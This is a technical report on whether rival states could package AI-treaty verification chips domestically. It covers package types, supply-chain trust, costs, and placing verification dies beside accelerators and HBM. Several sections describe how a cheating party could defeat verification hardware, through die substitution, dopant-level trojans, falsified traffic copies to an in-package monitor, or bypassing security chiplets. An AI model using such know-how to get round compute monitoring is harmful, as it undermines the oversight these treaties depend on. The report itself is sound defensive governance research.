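# Packaging verification chips for AI treaties: whether every party can do it at home

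## What a verification chip is and how chips are packaged

A verification chip is a small chip that measures, records, checks or signs evidence about what AI hardware is doing. Researchers propose such chips for a situation in which two rival states agree to limit AI development and each wants to check the other's data centres using electronics it can trust. Packaging, a late step in manufacturing, is one of many reasons that trust is hard to establish. Every chip leaves the silicon factory as a bare sliver and passes through a packaging plant before anyone can solder it to a circuit board. Somebody at the plant could swap it for another chip or alter it. The question is whether each state could package the chips at home, and how much trust it would gain by doing so.

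No state has signed such a treaty, but drafts exist. One of them, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require parties to accept continuous on-site verification of how they use the chips in declared computing clusters. If the treaty's technical body judged the available methods too weak, operators would have to switch the hardware off, and a state could lose the use of its own data centres. Inspectors or some other approved method would confirm that the hardware stayed off.

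In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: confirming that a state's declarations about its computing are accurate and that the computing is within the rules, and confirming that the state is doing no large-scale computing it has not declared. They list six methods. Three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies) and three on hardware (security features inside the AI chips, taps on the network, and sensors such as power meters). They expect that a determined state could get around the hardware methods until research makes substantial progress.

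### Who has to trust the chip

The prover is the party whose data centre is being checked, and the verifier is the party checking it. In a treaty between rivals, each state would usually be both.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the worst of both parties. The prover may be a government colluding with all its domestic companies to run forbidden work in secret. The verifier may be an equally united state that wants to use the inspection equipment to steal the prover's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), code and training data.

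A party that depends on a chip behaving correctly is a relying party. Suppose a chip monitors a network cable and sends the verifier a hash of the traffic, which is a short fingerprint computed from the data that does not reveal it. The verifier and the prover are both relying parties. The verifier depends on the chip to hash all of the traffic correctly, because otherwise the prover could hide work. The prover depends on the chip to send out only hashes, because otherwise secrets could leak.

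Trust in a chip is unilateral when only one party trusts it and mutual when both rivals do. The distinction matters for what home assembly might achieve, because a state that packages a chip in its own plant has a reason to trust it that its rival lacks. Even for unilateral trust, Cankaya sets a strict standard, under which a party treats every digital device as untrusted, inspected or not, unless that party both fabricated and assembled it domestically. Packaging a chip at home meets the assembly requirement but not the fabrication requirement.

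### Where verification chips would sit

Designers have proposed putting verification chips in several places in a data centre. These places differ in how much data the chip must handle and how close it is to the AI accelerator, the processor (such as a data-centre GPU) that trains and runs AI models.

The security module on a server board is furthest from the accelerator's main work. Many servers have a plug-in card for management and security, built to a shared standard called the Datacenter Secure Control Module. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider replacing that card with one that also does verification. Operators can swap the card easily, and it already has access to readings such as the board's power use. But it sits off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

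The guarantee processor belongs to a more ambitious scheme called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditable processor that sits between an accelerator and the outside world, shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the accelerator, and checks the accelerator's use against agreed rules. They want all parties to trust this processor, so they call for an open-source design and a supply chain monitored to every party's satisfaction. Petrie and Aarne leave its physical form open. It could be a chiplet (a small separate die) built into future accelerators, a block within some other die, or a plug-in device for existing accelerators. They would also like it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator, so it may not be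 very small.

A network tap copies or intercepts the data on a network link. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world, each with logic that hashes the data passing through it. A single 100-gigabit-per-second link, a typical size at the edge of a data centre, carries millions of packets every second. Cankaya and colleagues have estimated the design's cost and simulated it, but still call for tests on real hardware.

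The last kind of chip controls a sensor or an enclosure. It might read a power meter, or detect a breach in a tamper-proof case and wipe the secret keys inside. These chips handle very little data. In the flexHEG design, the tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

### From design to finished chip

A chip begins as a written description of its logic. A design house turns the description into a layout, a file of geometric shapes, and the foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) develops masks from the layout, according to HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains*. The foundry uses the masks like stencils to print many copies of the circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and tests the copies while they are still on the wafer. A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, bare pieces of silicon that each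 hold one copy. A packaging plant mounts each good die in a package and seals it, and a final test checks that the finished part works.

Some manufacturers design, fabricate and package their own chips. Many others send their wafers to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT), which does only the packaging and testing. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, says a single chip may be handled by design teams in several countries, suppliers of design software and of ready-made circuit blocks, mask shops, foundries, assembly and test houses, and distributors. It notes that no company can see the whole supply chain. According to Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, which covers chips for secure computing, up to ten parties have access between fabrication and delivery.

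A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit, often one that lies dormant until something triggers it. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) lists design, fabrication and packaging as the stages at which one can be inserted. Careful analysis of the design files can expose a trojan added at the design stage. One added at the foundry is much harder to find, partly because the foundry need not put it in every chip. If one chip in a batch of 100 has a trojan and the buyer destroys five at random to examine them, there is a 95% chance that the bad chip is not among the five.

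The same arithmetic applies to a packaging plant, which could also use a cruder method called die substitution, putting a different die into the package from the one it should contain. Once the plant has sealed the package, the buyer cannot examine the circuits without opening the part, which usually ruins it. The final test would not help much, because a substitute built for the purpose could behave normally until triggered, and the test may take place in the same plant. False labels are even simpler. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) describes chips on which someone has replaced the markings on the package or the die. It also lists assembly plants and test facilities, along with foundries, as places that might secretly make extra copies of a design.

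There are defences, but none is complete. Manufacturers commonly burn an identity number into tiny fuses on each die during wafer test. Cankaya writes in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that this number typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it, and that the foundry writes it before the die leaves for packaging. A buyer could compare the number with the foundry's records. This would catch a careless swap, but a state able to make a convincing substitute die could presumably copy a number onto it too.

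In a stronger scheme, every company signs for what it passes on. In *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain* (Semiconductor Engineering), Tom Katsioulas of Archon Design Solutions describes a chain in which the wafer maker, the packaging house and the board maker each sign a certificate that refers back to the previous one. The signatures show who vouched for a part, but they may do little to reassure rival states, since the packaging house that signs could have swapped the part itself.

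*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys countermeasures from design through manufacturing. It concludes that no single one protects well enough and recommends layering them, with the strictest assurance for the most critical chips. Cankaya and colleagues draw on that survey when they list die substitution among the attacks that no patch can repair once the chip is in service. A state could respond by packaging its chips itself, though the difficulty would depend on the kind of package.

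### Four families of package

A package connects the die to the circuit board, protects it and carries away its heat. The metal pads on a die are tiny and far too close together for an ordinary circuit board to reach, so the package spreads them out to contacts that a board can use. The die needs protection because bare silicon is brittle and its fine metal corrodes. Cooling is trivial for a chip that draws a fraction of a watt, but it is one of the main design difficulties for an accelerator that draws hundreds of watts or more.

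Packages come in many types, but four families cover most of what a verification chip might use. They are listed below in rough order of difficulty.

**Leadframe with wire bonds.** The plant glues the die to a stamped or etched metal frame, connects the die's pads to the frame with fine metal wires, one at a time, and moulds plastic around the assembly. The parts of the frame that stick out or lie exposed underneath are the contacts that the board maker solders. The familiar black rectangle with metal legs is a leadframe package. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023) classes several standard leadframe packages as "legacy packaging" and finds that they are still used where cost matters more than performance.

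**Organic substrate with wire bonds.** The die sits on a substrate, a small circuit board of resin and copper, instead of a metal frame, and is connected by the same kind of wires. The substrate has several layers of wiring, which can cross over one another and end in a grid of solder balls across the whole underside of the package. This allows many more external contacts than a frame with leads around its edge, but the plant must obtain substrates from specialised suppliers.

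**Flip chip on an organic substrate.** The plant turns the die face down and joins it to the substrate through solder or copper bumps spread over the die's face, without wires. Wire bonds normally start near the edge of the die, so doubling the length of its sides roughly doubles the room for them, but it quadruples the room for bumps, which use the whole face. The connections are also much shorter, which helps with fast signals. But someone has to form the bumps while the dies are still on the wafer, the substrate needs finer wiring, and the plant has to place the die accurately because the joints are out of sight once it is down.

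**Advanced packaging** joins several dies inside one package so closely that they work almost as a single chip. A plant can place the dies side by side on an interposer (a layer with very fine wiring), link neighbouring dies through a small silicon bridge embedded in the substrate, or stack them vertically. AI accelerators depend on advanced packaging because they need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies, right beside the processor. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* reports that Nvidia's and AMD's data-centre GPUs use CoWoS, an interposer process from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC.

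Some packages fit none of the four. In wafer-level packaging, for instance, the manufacturer builds thin layers of wiring directly over the die and can omit the conventional substrate. Phone makers use many wafer-level packages.

### Where "advanced" begins

The industry has no agreed definition of "advanced" packaging, and the disagreement is over flip chip, which a moderately fast verification chip might need. Amkor, a large American OSAT, counts flip chip as advanced in its accounts, along with memory and wafer-level work, and counts the rest of its wire-bond packaging as "mainstream". In the second quarter of 2026, it reported sales of $1,557 million for advanced products and services, about 82% of the total, and $341 million for mainstream ones. This category is too broad to isolate whatever is scarce about packaging for AI accelerators.

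Market analysts differ too. Saroha (2026), in slides for the research firm Yole Group, plots flip chip on the same advanced-packaging roadmap as silicon interposers and embedded bridges. The roadmap sorts technologies by pitch, the distance from one connection to the next, and by the number of connections per square millimetre. In a square grid, a pitch of p micrometres gives (1000/p)² connections per square millimetre, so halving the pitch from 100 to 50 micrometres raises the number from 100 to 400. By these measures packaging is a continuous scale, and any line dividing it into categories is partly a matter of convention.

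TechInsights' *Why the Advanced Packaging Semiconductor Market No Longer Moves as One* sorts packages by structure instead. It treats leadframe and substrate-based packages as the conventional bulk of the market and separates them from 2.5D packages (dies side by side on an interposer or bridge) and 3D packages (stacked dies). Flip chip on an organic substrate would presumably count as conventional. TechInsights forecasts 115 billion packages for logic chips in 2026, with substrate-based types the largest group. Semiconductor Engineering's *Advanced Packaging Traceability And Root Cause Analysis* describes traditional packaging as protecting and connecting a single die, which would also include a lone flip-chip die.

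Dollar figures for advanced packaging are also hard to compare. Yole Group's *Market Monitor* values it at $54 billion in 2025, excluding final test, whereas Amkor's advanced category includes related test services.

These differences matter for a treaty because "this chip does not need advanced packaging" can mean that wire bonds are enough, which is a strong claim about how simple the chip is, or only that the chip needs no interposer, bridge or stack, in which case it may still need flip chip. The narrower definition of "advanced packaging" is more useful here, so this report uses the term for joining several dies through an interposer, a silicon bridge or vertical stacking, and not for ordinary flip chip.

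There are three positions on what packaging implies for verification chips. The first is that chips made on mature nodes, the older manufacturing processes of 28 nanometres and above, need only cheap and widespread packaging, so each party could assemble its own without trusting a foreign plant. The second is the objection that a verification chip placed beside an AI accelerator needs advanced packaging, which few companies can do. The third, which Cankaya and colleagues have worked out in most detail, is to do the checking on the network, where each side relies on its own chips and no processor has to be trusted by both.

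## The case that simple packaging lets each party assemble its own chips

None of the main proposals for AI verification contains the full argument for home assembly. The version below is reconstructed from claims that several authors make separately, often for other purposes.

1. The chip has a small task.
2. A chip with a small task fits on a mature-node die with few connections and low power.
3. Such a die fits a leadframe package or some other wire-bonded package.
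4. Many states can make packages of that kind.
5. So no party needs to send its chips to a packaging plant it distrusts.

### Who holds the premises

The claim that a verification chip's task is small has the widest support. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that an auxiliary processor used for governance needs much less performance than the main AI chip. Baker and colleagues want the devices that collect data in a data centre to be as simple as possible, so that both sides can vet them. Cankaya proposes a network tap built only from fixed logic, which nobody can reprogram. It would read the addressing and transport information in each packet and hash the contents without interpreting them, which would leave an attacker very little to exploit.

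Cankaya keeps these chips small partly by leaving the heavy computation to other machines. Powerful processors re-run samples of the AI workload and screen them for violations, while the small chips around them only hash and compare data and control what information may leave. A state that assembled the small chips at home would still need to get the powerful processors from somewhere.

It is also unclear how much access a chip beside the accelerator would need. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers a separate secure processor that classifies workloads, for example as training or ordinary use. Reading the accelerator's performance counters, which are running tallies of its activity, might be enough. But the processor might instead have to inspect the accelerator's memory, which would be a much more demanding task.

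*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the clearest support for mature nodes. They observe that an AI chip needs leading-edge manufacturing to compete, but most other functions, such as sensors and data transmission, do not. Verification hardware placed away from the AI chip could have a narrow purpose and come from an older factory. They think such hardware might be ready after as little as several months of focused effort. The IEEE Electronics Packaging Society (2026) also lists security among the functions that designers can build on mature or specialised processes. However, it is discussing packages that combine several dies, so it supports the use of mature nodes but not simple packaging.

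"Mature" here matches what US federal regulations call "legacy". Under eCFR's *§ 231.107 Legacy semiconductor*, a logic chip is legacy if it belongs to the 28-nanometre generation or an older one.

The weakest part of the argument is the inference, from the chip's small task, that the die would have few connections and draw little power. Neither claim appears in these works, nor does any discussion of leadframes or wire bonds. The evidence that a small security chip fits such a package is that manufacturers have sold them commercially that way for decades. Whether many states can make the packages depends on each country's plants and the machines it can import.

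### Who would accept the conclusion

Cankaya comes closest to requiring home assembly. In that design, cameras and guards continuously watch the people and cabling in a data centre, and inspectors examine random samples of analogue parts, such as the glass splitters that copy an optical signal. Inspection works for a splitter because it contains no logic. Anything that processes information must instead be fabricated and assembled domestically.

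This rule rests on two pieces of evidence. First, researchers have built hardware trojans by changing only the dopants, the impurities that set how silicon conducts. These trojans add no gates and leave the layout unchanged, so they are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Second, by Cankaya's account, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely minimal chips. If states can't build a processor that they all trust, each can still try to make one that it trusts.

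The rule is hard to reconcile with another of Cankaya's requirements, that the system use existing components and be deployable within weeks or months. Cankaya suggests building taps from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the user configures after manufacture. American companies sell many of the leading FPGAs but have them fabricated in Taiwan, so on a strict reading of the rule even the United States could not rely on them. Cankaya mentions FPGAs with hardened supply chains, already used in air-defence networks, and also proposes using several minimal devices from different supply chains that check one another. It is unclear whether that redundancy could exempt a device from the domestic rule.

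Baker and colleagues set a looser standard, suggesting that a verifier might avoid deliberate backdoors by buying its hardware from suppliers it trusts. It could also run the same computation on devices from different suppliers, which would expose a backdoor unless the suppliers had coordinated. Under this standard, a state without its own packaging plant could use an ally's. They also point out that research on hardware security often treats the manufacturer or the assembly and test company as untrusted.

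But Baker and colleagues would also have the prover oversee the manufacture and assembly of devices that the verifier installs in the prover's data centre. This could complicate home assembly, because even if a verifier built its own plant to keep its rival away from its chips, the rival might insist on sending observers.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a device with two security processors, one designed and manufactured by each of two rival blocs to a shared specification. Everything passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Each bloc then needs to trust only its own chip, and a country outside both can trust the pair as long as the blocs do not collude. Aarne and Petrie think the extra security overhead might be bearable, and give the example of a rise from 5% to 10%. The two chips would still need an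 enclosure that both blocs trust, or several enclosures nested inside one another. The proposal does not mention packaging, but it gives each bloc an obvious reason to package its own processor.

Harack and colleagues start from similar premises but treat the simplicity of verification hardware as a reason to make it cooperatively, perhaps in an older factory, with each side checking the work. Aarne and Petrie also describe shared production, in which representatives of each bloc would be present in the plant, cameras would run continuously, and someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. Inspectors would then examine a small random sample of finished devices much more closely.

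Sampling is better at catching large-scale cheating than small-scale cheating. If inspectors examine each device with probability *p*, the chance that they pick at least one of *n* compromised devices is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Aarne and Petrie use a sampling rate of one in a thousand, which gives a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. With only ten compromised devices, the chance falls to about 1%. That may be too low if a single compromised device could do serious damage, and they say that one might be enough to extract a powerful model from the monitored system. A party that packages its own chips does not need sampling to catch tampering by a foreign packaging plant, though its rival might still want to inspect the packaged chips.

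*If you can't trust then verify*, a forum commentary on Cankaya's proposal, also gives some informal support for trusting domestic chips. It describes two sides that each feared sabotage by the other's spy agency but felt safe enough relying on their own chips. This is one recollection, and it doesn't cover where anyone packaged the chips.

### How a plant assembles a wire-bonded chip

Small security chips often come in a quad flat no-lead (QFN) package, a leadframe package with flat contacts on its underside instead of legs. Assembly begins when finished wafers arrive from the foundry. A standard 300-millimetre wafer is about three-quarters of a millimetre thick, which is too thick for a package that may itself be less than a millimetre high, so a machine grinds down the back until a few tenths of a millimetre or less remain. The plant then mounts the wafer on sticky tape, which holds the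 dies in position while a saw with a thin diamond blade cuts along the blank lanes between the circuits.

The next machine, a die bonder, uses the results of the wafer test to find the good dies. It lifts each one off the tape and presses it onto a dab of adhesive, usually silver-filled epoxy, on a copper leadframe. An oven cures the adhesive. The leadframe is a strip with places for dozens or hundreds of chips, so later machines can handle many chips together.

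Wire bonding makes the electrical connections. The bonder feeds metal wire, typically about 20 micrometres across (thinner than most human hair), through a ceramic nozzle, and a spark melts the tip into a ball. The bonder presses this ball onto a pad on the die while applying heat and ultrasonic vibration, until the two metals join. It then draws the wire in a low loop to the leadframe, presses it down to make the second joint, and breaks it off. Plants used gold wire for decades, but many have moved to copper because it is cheaper. Copper is harder, though, so the operator has to tune the machine more carefully to avoid cracking the structures under the pad. A modern bonder can complete more than ten wires a second.

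A press then closes a heated mould around the strip and forces in epoxy filled with powdered silica, at around 175 degrees Celsius. The epoxy sets within a few minutes and finishes curing over several hours in an oven. Next the plant coats the exposed copper with tin so that solder will stick to it, unless the leadframe came with a suitable finish. A laser marks the part number on top, and a saw or punch separates the strip into individual chips. A package with legs also needs a tool that trims and bends them.

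Each packaged chip then goes through a final test. A handling machine places the chip in a socket, and a tester powers it up and compares its responses with the expected ones. Manufacturers of security chips may also load secret keys around this stage. A state that cared enough about its chips to package them at home would presumably want to control the key loading too.

Moisture trapped in the plastic can crack a package during soldering, and a badly tuned bonder can make joints that pass the final test but fail a year later. But these are familiar problems with published remedies, and an established line usually turns more than 99% of the good dies it receives into working chips. If seven steps each succeeded 99.9% of the time, the combined yield would be 0.999⁷, or about 99.3%. A new plant would probably do worse at first, but the loss would hardly matter because the dies for chips this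 small are cheap.

### What assembly would cost

Wire-bonded assembly costs roughly one US cent per pin by an old industry rule of thumb, and simple packages made in very large numbers can cost less. At one cent per pin, a 32-pin chip would cost about 32 cents to assemble, not counting the die or extensive testing.

A treaty might need many of these chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that verification with small margins of error could take millions of devices, with one sensor or network tap for every AI chip in a data centre. For scale, they cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million of its H100 accelerators in 2024. A verifier willing to accept larger errors could use far fewer devices, perhaps one sensor per server rack.

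Suppose a state wanted two million verification chips with 32 wires each. At ten wires a second, one wire bonder running continuously would attach all 64 million wires in about 74 days. A few bonders would leave ample time for maintenance and bad batches. If each die were two millimetres square, a 300-millimetre wafer would hold around 16,000 of them, so the state would need about 125 wafers. These would fit in five standard 25-wafer carriers, so the whole order could travel from the foundry in a shipment small enough to keep under guard.

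At a cent per pin, assembling the two million chips would cost $640,000. A new national plant would cost more, because a single modest order would have to cover its building, machines and staff. But even a $20 million line used only for these chips would add just $10 to the cost of each one. Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $30,000 per H100, so 1% is $300 per accelerator. The cost of wire-bonded assembly is therefore unlikely to stop a state. Designing the chip and persuading anyone that the design is sound would probably cost more.

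### Security chips sold in simple packages

Chips that do similar work already come in simple packages. One example is the trusted platform module (TPM), a small chip on a computer's main board that stores keys and records the software the computer started with. Another is the secure element, which holds keys for a device such as a sensor or a phone and signs messages with them. A verification chip that signed readings from a power meter would do much the same job.

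| Chip | Job | Package | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon SLB 9670 | TPM | QFN | 32 |
| STMicroelectronics ST33TPHF2E | TPM | Small package with legs, or QFN | 28 or 32 |
| NXP SE050 | Secure element | QFN | 20 |
| Microchip ATECC608B | Secure element | Small package with legs, or flat no-lead | 8 |
| Lattice MachXO3D | FPGA that guards a server's start-up software | QFN, or ball grid on an organic substrate | 72, or 256 to 484 |

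Manufacturers often leave the process node out of the public datasheets for such chips, but Infineon has advertised payment card security chips made at 28 nanometres, the most advanced node that counts as mature here. Payment cards are also the largest example of simple assembly combined with serious security, with billions made each year. In a typical card, the chip sits behind the gold contact plate, connected by a few wires and sealed under a drop of resin.

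The open designs that Aarne and Petrie suggest as starting points would be packaged in different ways. OpenTitan is a complete design for a standalone security chip, and the Taiwanese company Nuvoton manufactures a version of it. Caliptra is a block that a designer builds into a larger processor. It has no package of its own, so a Caliptra block inside an accelerator would be packaged with the accelerator and would be just as difficult to assemble at home. A state that wanted to assemble its own chips would have to choose a standalone design.

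Some security chips use other kinds of package, mostly to save space. Infineon has sold an embedded SIM, the chip that identifies a phone or connected machine to a mobile network, in a wafer-level package measuring 2.5 by 2.7 millimetres. Infineon also developed a flip-chip module for smart cards with the card maker Giesecke & Devrient. Removing the wires and the resin over them made the module thinner and sturdier, which is useful in a card that gets bent. Flip chip and wafer-level packaging were commercial choices in these cases. A verification chip on a server board would not need to be so small or thin, so a treaty could accept a larger package.

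### When a mature-node chip needs more than wire bonds

The most serious problem with the argument is that a chip's node does not determine its package. The node describes how finely the foundry can build transistors. The package depends much more on how many signals cross the edge of the die, how fast they are, and how much power the die consumes. A 28-nanometre die can have many fast signals and consume a lot of power.

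The 7-series FPGAs now sold by AMD illustrate this, since all are 28-nanometre parts. The cheapest high-speed family, Artix-7, comes in either wire-bonded or flip-chip packages, while the faster Kintex-7 comes only in flip-chip packages. The Virtex-7 2000T, which was exceptionally large when it appeared in 2011, puts four dies side by side on a silicon interposer. This is advanced packaging even in the narrow sense, at a node that American regulators now call legacy. Cankaya suggests using FPGAs for network taps.

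The argument therefore needs the task to involve both little logic and little data. Reading a power meter meets both conditions. Hashing the traffic on a network link needs a modest amount of logic, but Cankaya and colleagues want their device to handle at least one link of 100 gigabits per second. The serial connection on an Infineon SLB 9670 runs at up to 43 megahertz, which carries about 43 megabits per second in each direction. The network link is more than two thousand times faster. Harack and colleagues list data transmission among the functions that do not need leading-edge manufacturing. They may well be right about the process node, but it does not follow that wire bonds would be enough.

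The argument is therefore much stronger for some verification chips than for others. A controller for a sensor or a tamper-detecting case resembles the security chips that manufacturers already sell in leadframe packages. A basic security module on a server board does too, although an FPGA used as one may have an organic substrate. A tap on a fast link probably needs at least flip chip. A guarantee processor could need either simple or more advanced packaging, depending on whether it only checks permissions or also handles the accelerator's traffic.

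Dividing a fast link among many slow chips could keep their packaging simple, but some component would still have to receive the signal at full speed and split it up. Cankaya raises a related problem with optical links, where a transceiver containing a sophisticated signal processor has to turn light into bits before any tap can hash them. Cankaya warns that securing the supply chain for such processors takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one state needs to trust them. A state that packages its hashing chip at home might therefore still have to feed it data through a component from someone else's plant.

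## The case that chips beside an AI accelerator need advanced packaging

An AI accelerator shares a package with its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and much of what a verifier would like to see never leaves that package. The model's weights, the data it is processing and its intermediate results travel between processor and memory over very short wires. A verifier could learn what the accelerator was computing from a chip that read this traffic, but would have to infer it from the package's output if the chip were outside. To read the traffic directly, the chip would have to be in the package too, and only advanced packaging can put it there. According to this objection, a verification chip would therefore need the same packaging as the accelerator next to it, even if it were small or made in an old factory.

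According to Petrie and Aarne, a verifier with access to HBM could check claims about a model's architecture and take snapshots of the accelerator's memory for a later audit. Other measurements reveal less. Power readings, for instance, are hard to falsify without altering the hardware, but they mainly indicate the type of work under way. Baker and colleagues point out that accelerators may encrypt the data they exchange, particularly under Confidential Computing, a set of hardware features that shields a running workload from the rest of the machine. A tap outside the package would then need the keys to read this traffic, while a die inside might see the data before it is encrypted.

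The package also gives some physical protection. Someone who wants to feed false signals to a chip on a circuit board can cut and rewire copper tracks that are visible to the naked eye. The connections inside an accelerator package are far smaller and lie under hardened resin. Petrie and Aarne expect that tampering with logic on the accelerator chip itself would probably require a tool such as a focused ion beam machine, which cuts and rebuilds circuits at a microscopic scale.

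### How a plant builds an accelerator package

A current HBM stack has 1,024 or 2,048 data connections, depending on its generation, and an accelerator may have eight stacks. An ordinary organic substrate cannot fit that much wiring into the space between the dies, so accelerators use an interposer or silicon bridges.

TSMC's *CoWoS®* describes three versions of its "chip on wafer on substrate" interposer process. CoWoS-S uses a single piece of silicon with an area of up to about 2,700 square millimetres, 3.3 times the largest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper, with wires and gaps as narrow as two micrometres. CoWoS-L embeds small pieces of silicon in a moulded interposer and uses the finest wiring, with copper lines less than a micrometre wide, only to link neighbouring dies. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator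 uses CoWoS-L to join two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, according to TrendForce.

To make a silicon interposer, the foundry starts with a blank wafer. It etches narrow holes into the wafer and fills them with copper to make vertical connections called through-silicon vias, then builds fine horizontal wiring on top. Meanwhile, the makers of the processor and memory form microbumps (tiny solder-tipped bumps) on their own dies and test the dies, because one bad die can ruin the whole package, including the good dies in it.

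SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion* describes the next stage. The plant coats the interposer wafer with flux, which cleans the metal so that solder will stick, and a machine places each die face down on its pads. An oven melts the solder. After washing off the flux, the plant fills the narrow gap under each die with a resin called underfill and bakes it hard to protect the microbumps from mechanical stress. The plant then moulds more resin around the dies, polishes the top flat, turns the wafer over and grinds down the back.

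The plant grinds the wafer to expose the lower ends of the vias and forms larger bumps on them. It then saws the wafer into separate assemblies, mounts each one on an organic substrate, fits a lid or other cooling hardware, and tests the finished package.

Many of these steps resemble ordinary flip-chip assembly on a much smaller scale. Microbumps are commonly 50 micrometres apart or less. At 50 micrometres, nearly seven times as many fit into a given area as ordinary flip-chip bumps 130 micrometres apart. The machine has to place each die to within a few micrometres, and a large, thin interposer can warp enough in the oven to pull joints apart.

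Intel's EMIB process avoids the large interposer. Intel's *Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) revolutionizes chip packaging interconnect technology* (2025) explains that the substrate maker glues a small silicon bridge into a cavity in the substrate and builds more wiring layers over it. The packaging plant then attaches the dies in a standard assembly process. Each die needs microbumps where it meets the bridge and larger bumps elsewhere (Chip Scale Review, 2023). A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vias through the bridge to improve the power supply to HBM.

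Intel reports assembly yields comparable to those of an ordinary flip-chip package "of equal complexity". An ordinary package as complex as an accelerator would also be hard to make, so comparable yields could still be low.

### Adding a verification die

In either process, the plant would add the verification die when it placed the processor and the HBM. The accelerator's designers would first have to make room for the die and design its wiring. The die would need microbumps even if it came from a 28-nanometre line and did almost nothing.

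Placing the verification die inside the package does not guarantee that it sees all the memory traffic. The memory wires run so fast that attaching a branch to each one would distort the signals. The die could instead sit between the processor and the memory and relay everything, but this would slow memory access. The processor could also send the die a copy of the traffic, but a malicious processor could falsify the copy. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar problem with security chiplets in general: a chiplet can check only what the network inside the package delivers to it, so a malicious neighbour can try to bypass it.

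The extra die would reduce yield slightly. Suppose a package holds ten parts, counting each HBM stack as one, and the plant attaches each part successfully 99.5% of the time. Then 0.995¹⁰, or 95.1%, of packages are good, and an eleventh part lowers that to 94.6%. If each failure destroyed $5,000 of parts, the extra die would add about $24 of scrap per package. That is affordable, but the accelerator's maker would bear the loss. Because it generally cannot replace a bad die once the underfill has set, it would presumably want a say in how the verification die was built and tested.

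Heat depends on how much work the die does. Petrie and Aarne put the heat output of an Nvidia B200 accelerator at up to 1,200 watts. A die that only signed small records would add almost no heat, although it would have to withstand the heat of the chips beside it. A guarantee processor that matched one of a Blackwell's 192 processing units would draw about 6 watts if it were as efficient as the accelerator, or about 60 watts if it were made on a mature node and used ten times as much energy per operation. The package is already difficult to cool. TSMC's *Off-chip Interconnect* describes heat as more of a concern when a processor shares a package with HBM, but it also presents liquid cooling for packages of up to 2,000 watts, so the extra heat might be manageable.

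Design time is a bigger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years from starting work to change all leading accelerator designs. The estimate covers hardware built into the accelerator's circuit board as well as its main chip, so it is not specific to packaging. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new accelerators to displace the old ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a similar estimate for on-chip mechanisms, with 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread deployment. Harack and colleagues estimated only several months for simple hardware away from the AI chip.

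No plant could realistically add a die to a finished accelerator package. This approach would therefore leave out every accelerator already installed, and a treaty would need another way to monitor those.

### Proposals that place logic this close

Besides a chiplet or a block on another die, Petrie and Aarne consider building the guarantee processor into future HBM. They also describe a stronger arrangement, an interlock, in which all data and instructions entering the accelerator must pass through a component that the guarantee processor can read. An interlock could greatly reduce how much the verifier needs to know about the accelerator's internal design. However, it would have to keep up with the accelerator, and they note that speed and delay requirements become stricter and space becomes tighter closer to the processor die. If the interlock also had to encrypt the data, they estimate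 that covering all HBM traffic would take the equivalent of about 11% of an H100's computing power, compared with about 0.5% for traffic over the PCIe connection to the rest of the server.

HBM itself appeals to them because every leading accelerator uses it, it is hard to manufacture, and it varies less between accelerators than many other parts. Logic inside it could take snapshots of memory and recheck random samples of the accelerator's calculations. When they wrote, in April 2025, HBM had little or no programmable logic.

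Each HBM stack rests on a base die that connects the memory to the processor. Memory makers started building base dies on logic processes with the HBM4 generation, according to 권 (2026) in *삼성도 TSMC와 손잡나…‘맞춤형 HBM’이 허문 반도체 경계*. Samsung uses its own 4-nanometre process, and SK hynix uses one of TSMC's. In August 2026 Nvidia unveiled NVHBM, which moves the memory controller from the accelerator into the base die. Since the controller handles every read and write, a guarantee block beside it would be very well placed.

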